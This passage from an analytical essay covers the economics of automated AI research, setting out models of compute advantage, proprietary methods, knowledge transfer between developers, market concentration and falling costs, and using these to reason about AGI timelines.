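The number of chips per person also matters. A small developer might have 100 staff and enough compute to do the work of 1,000 researchers on tasks that AI can perform, while a large one might have 1,000 staff and enough compute to do the work of a million. If AI can do 90 per cent of research tasks, Tadepalli's formula gives the small developer 11 times the research output of its staff alone, and the large one about 200 times. The small developer would gain almost nothing if AI could do more of the tasks, because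 it would have no more chips to run it on.

### How much of the frontier lead is secret

A faster research loop gives the leader a lasting advantage only if rivals can't quickly get its discoveries. A given delay also matters more when progress is faster. At the frontier's recent pace, a developer four months behind trails the leader by about 5 ECI points. If progress were ten times as fast, the same delay would leave it 47 points behind. Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation could bring a tenfold acceleration within about 1.5 years, if the return to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill between developers could become large gaps in capability.

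Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from methods that only its developer has. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then estimated

$$\text{logit}(\text{score}) = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i,$$

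where $C$ is training compute, $\delta_t$ captures progress shared by all developers in a period, $\nu_j$ captures the lasting advantage of developer $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever is particular to one model. Dividing any of the last three terms by $\beta_c$ and raising 10 to that power converts it into an equivalent amount of extra compute.

Shared progress over the period had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft's models performed as if they had 61 times as much compute as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's as if they had 2.3 times as much. Efficiency also varied among models from the same company, with a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

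At the frontier, though, compute was the main source of improvement. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also compared two small models that scored just above 15 per cent, Google's Flan UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The table shows how much each source contributed to each change in score, measured in log-odds.

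| Source of the change | Best models (score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%) | Small models (score rose from 16.6% to 18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Features of the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The compute used by the best model grew about 5,000-fold, enough to account for more than the whole improvement. Compute explained 77 per cent of the earlier model's performance and 88 per cent of the later one's. Among the small models, shared and private methods together made up for a 50-fold cut in compute. Private methods therefore did more to reduce the compute needed for modest capabilities than to raise the best score.

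This is good evidence that a small developer with clever methods could not have led the field in those years, but weaker evidence about what the leaders knew. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of training compute for the large closed models, though the main pattern held when they removed the models with estimated compute. The estimated advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are equivalent to using about 9 to 13 times as much compute, but none is statistically distinguishable from no advantage, so these companies could have had substantial secrets or none.

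The study has other limits as evidence about self-improvement. A developer that trains on a larger model's output looks efficient, even though another company may have paid to train the larger model. The sample also leaves out reasoning models, because the data don't include the compute they use while answering. When ten of them were added, frontier progress was estimated to depend less on scale, although compute remained the largest factor. Finally, an automated research loop would work mainly on methods, but the study covers a period in which compute grew so fast that methods had little chance to be the main source of progress.

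### When developers improve one another's research

Even if no developer could sustain the loop alone, a group of developers might do so by learning from one another. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this possibility. For a single developer, he defines a reproduction number,

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, $\chi$ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and training to reach the next model, and $\sigma$ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could raise productivity by 8 per cent, half of that benefit reaches the next model, and research becomes 5 per cent harder. Then $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.8, so each gain leads to a smaller one.

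With several developers, Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix. The entries on the diagonal describe how each developer's gains feed its own research, and the others describe how much it gets from its rivals. Gains compound if the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which they eventually grow from one round to the next, is above one. For two identical developers with an internal value of 0.8 and a transfer of $t$ in each direction,

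$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & t \\ t & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{growth factor} = 0.8 + t.$$

The table follows a 1-unit gain that starts with developer A. The transfer values are invented, and the rounds simplify Burtsev's continuous model.

| Round | A, low transfer (0.1) | B, low transfer (0.1) | A, high transfer (0.3) | B, high transfer (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
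| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

The gain fades if transfer is low but grows by 10 per cent a round if transfer is high, even though neither developer could sustain it alone. By round ten, developer B benefits as much as A.

Transfers raise the growth factor only if they go both ways. If B gives nothing back, the factor stays at 0.8 however much B receives from A. If B receives 0.6 and returns even 0.1, the factor rises to about 1.04. A small developer that only distils the leader's models therefore doesn't help the leader's research compound, but one that publishes useful improvements might.

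Compounding could also begin without anyone noticing. In Burtsev's model, the growth factor limits how much a gain can grow in each development cycle. At a factor of 1.1 and half a year per cycle, it would grow by at most 21 per cent a year, whatever the developers spent on research. More money and researchers speed up progress, but in the basic version of the model they don't move the system across the threshold. The growth can also end, because $\sigma$ rises as researchers exhaust one approach, though a new approach can restart it.

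Burtsev simulates three arrangements of developers. The times below start in 2026 and end at AGI or artificial superintelligence, each of which he represents by a point he chose on a capability scale.

| Arrangement | Research effort | Delay before gains return | Time to AGI | From AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories with weak transfer | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 6.1 years |
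| Open developers with strong transfer | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 2.8 years |
| Competing blocs with uneven transfer | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 years | 4.5 years |

Burtsev states that these scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. He chose the transfer values to show different mechanisms, and nobody has measured them for real developers. The open group finishes the last stage fastest because he assumed that its members learn a great deal from one another, which secrecy could prevent.

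### Why one developer has not taken the whole market

If the research loop favours the developer with the most chips, one company might end up running the only competitive one. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one producer can serve more cheaply than several. They pointed to average costs that fall as sales rise, the many industries that one model can serve, and early entrants' first access to chips, data and skilled staff. Growing secrecy makes it harder for latecomers to copy the early entrants.

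On cost alone, a single producer would be the most efficient, because rivals pay to train several models that do the same job. Vipra and Korinek thought that in practice a few producers might survive at the frontier, with intense competition behind it. They also thought that if models could improve themselves, rapid, sustained technical change would give a lasting advantage only to incumbents that made even larger investments in research, production and distribution at the same time.

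In mid-2023, OpenAI was clearly ahead and Anthropic was one of several challengers, but OpenAI's early lead did not keep rivals away. By late 2026, Anthropic's revenue rivalled OpenAI's, some of the two companies' models scored almost the same on the ECI, and Google and xAI had also released frontier models.

High fixed costs can still limit the number of developers without reducing it to one. If all customers together pay $M$ more than it costs to serve them, and each developer has fixed costs of $F$, the market can support at most

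$$n = \frac{M}{F}$$

developers without outside money. With $M$ at $40 billion and $F$ at $10 billion (invented figures), four developers can break even. If $M$ then triples every year while $F$ grows 3.5-fold, the number falls below two after five years. Several rivals in 2026 are therefore consistent with a slow drift towards monopoly, especially since investors can keep unprofitable developers going for a time. A research loop would speed up the drift if it raised every developer's fixed costs faster than it brought in customers.

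*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts instead that AI will resemble the electricity grid, with several providers charging close to commodity prices and most of the value going to users. That may well happen to older capabilities, which many companies can already supply. It hasn't happened yet at the frontier, where Anthropic still charges customers far more than it costs to serve them. If prices did fall close to the cost of serving, $M$ would shrink towards zero, and developers would need another way to pay for research.

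### Four ways costs could fall

How falling costs affect this competition depends on what becomes cheaper. The comparison below is inferred from the models above, and no study has tested it. It uses the same two developers, with compute budgets of $100 million and $10 billion and a starting gap of 30 ECI points, and assumes that one cost falls tenfold. Gains are for the next full training run.

| What becomes ten times cheaper | Large developer's gain | Small developer's gain | Gap afterwards |
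|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, for everyone | 15 points | 15 points | 30 points |
| Training, through a published algorithm | 15 points | 15 points | 30 points |
| Training, through the large developer's secret | 15 points | None | 45 points |
| Training, through the small developer's secret | None | 15 points | 15 points |
| Inference only | Up to 4 points | Up to 4 points | 30 points |

Cheaper chips help every buyer, so the gap between developers stays the same. If computing power per dollar improved tenfold, the small developer could run 100 of its experiments a year instead of ten. That might be enough for a useful loop if experiments of that size remain informative. If experiments have to grow with the leaders' training runs, the small developer would still be about as far behind. Cheaper chips also don't change whether research compounds on a fixed stock of hardware. They would tend to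 make progress gradual, because developers have to buy and install them, and at the recent rate a tenfold improvement takes almost six years.

A published algorithm works on chips that developers already own, so everyone can use it in their next training run. Publication gives small developers their best chance of taking part in compounding research, because in Burtsev's model strong transfers can bring a whole group above the threshold. Small developers may still gain less, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods save more in larger runs. With the invented scaling exponents used earlier, a run 100 times larger would save an extra factor of 4.6, widening the gap by about 10 points. Frequent publication of small improvements would keep progress steady, while one very large discovery would produce a sudden gain across the whole industry within months.

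Secrecy benefits whoever makes the discovery. If the large developer makes it, rivals may see nothing until it releases a model far ahead of theirs, so this case is the most likely to look sudden from outside. The large developer's own research would have to be strong enough to compound without help, because secrecy also reduces what it learns from others. If the small developer makes the discovery, it closes half the gap but remains behind. It would then need to use its secret to get money for chips before a rival found the same method or hired away the people who knew it.

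Cheaper inference mostly helps people who use models and developers whose research is limited by a shortage of AI labour. The small developer could run 40,000 AI researchers, but they would still share ten experiments. It would do better to keep its current 4,000 and spend the $22.5 million it saves on four more experiments or on nearly doubling its final training run, which would add about 4 points.

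This alone is unlikely to get a small developer past the threshold, because Tadepalli's condition also requires gains in capability. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a further loop, in which AI makes inference cheaper, so developers can run more AI researchers, who then improve training. That loop adds to the main one and could get a developer that is already close past the threshold, but they think it is currently weak. Frontier capability would probably advance steadily, though use of existing models could expand suddenly.

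### When chips are scarce at any price

All four cases assume that a developer with enough money can get more compute. If chip production or power supply limits the amount available, better algorithms may not make research cheaper for a developer that has to rent chips. Suppose a small developer's training run takes 10 million chip-hours at $2 an hour, and a published method halves the time it needs. Each chip can now do twice as much valuable work, so large developers may be willing to pay up to $4 an hour for it. At that price, the small developer's run still costs $20 million, and the benefit goes to those who own chips or rent them at fixed prices.

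Who could run a research loop would then depend on long contracts such as Anthropic's. A small developer that found a better algorithm might earn more by selling it to a company with chips than by trying to use it.

A shortage of compute would also slow the leaders. Burtsev assumes, for illustration, that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that physical capacity grows about 28 per cent a year. If the available compute is eight times what AGI needs when the software is ready, hardware never delays progress. If it is only twice what AGI needs, the transition to superintelligence takes longer, and if it is three-quarters, AGI itself arrives late. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows much faster, at 3.3-fold a year. A 100-fold expansion takes 18 years at Burtsev's rate and about four at Epoch AI's, so a shortage would delay the leaders much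 less if factories kept up their recent pace.
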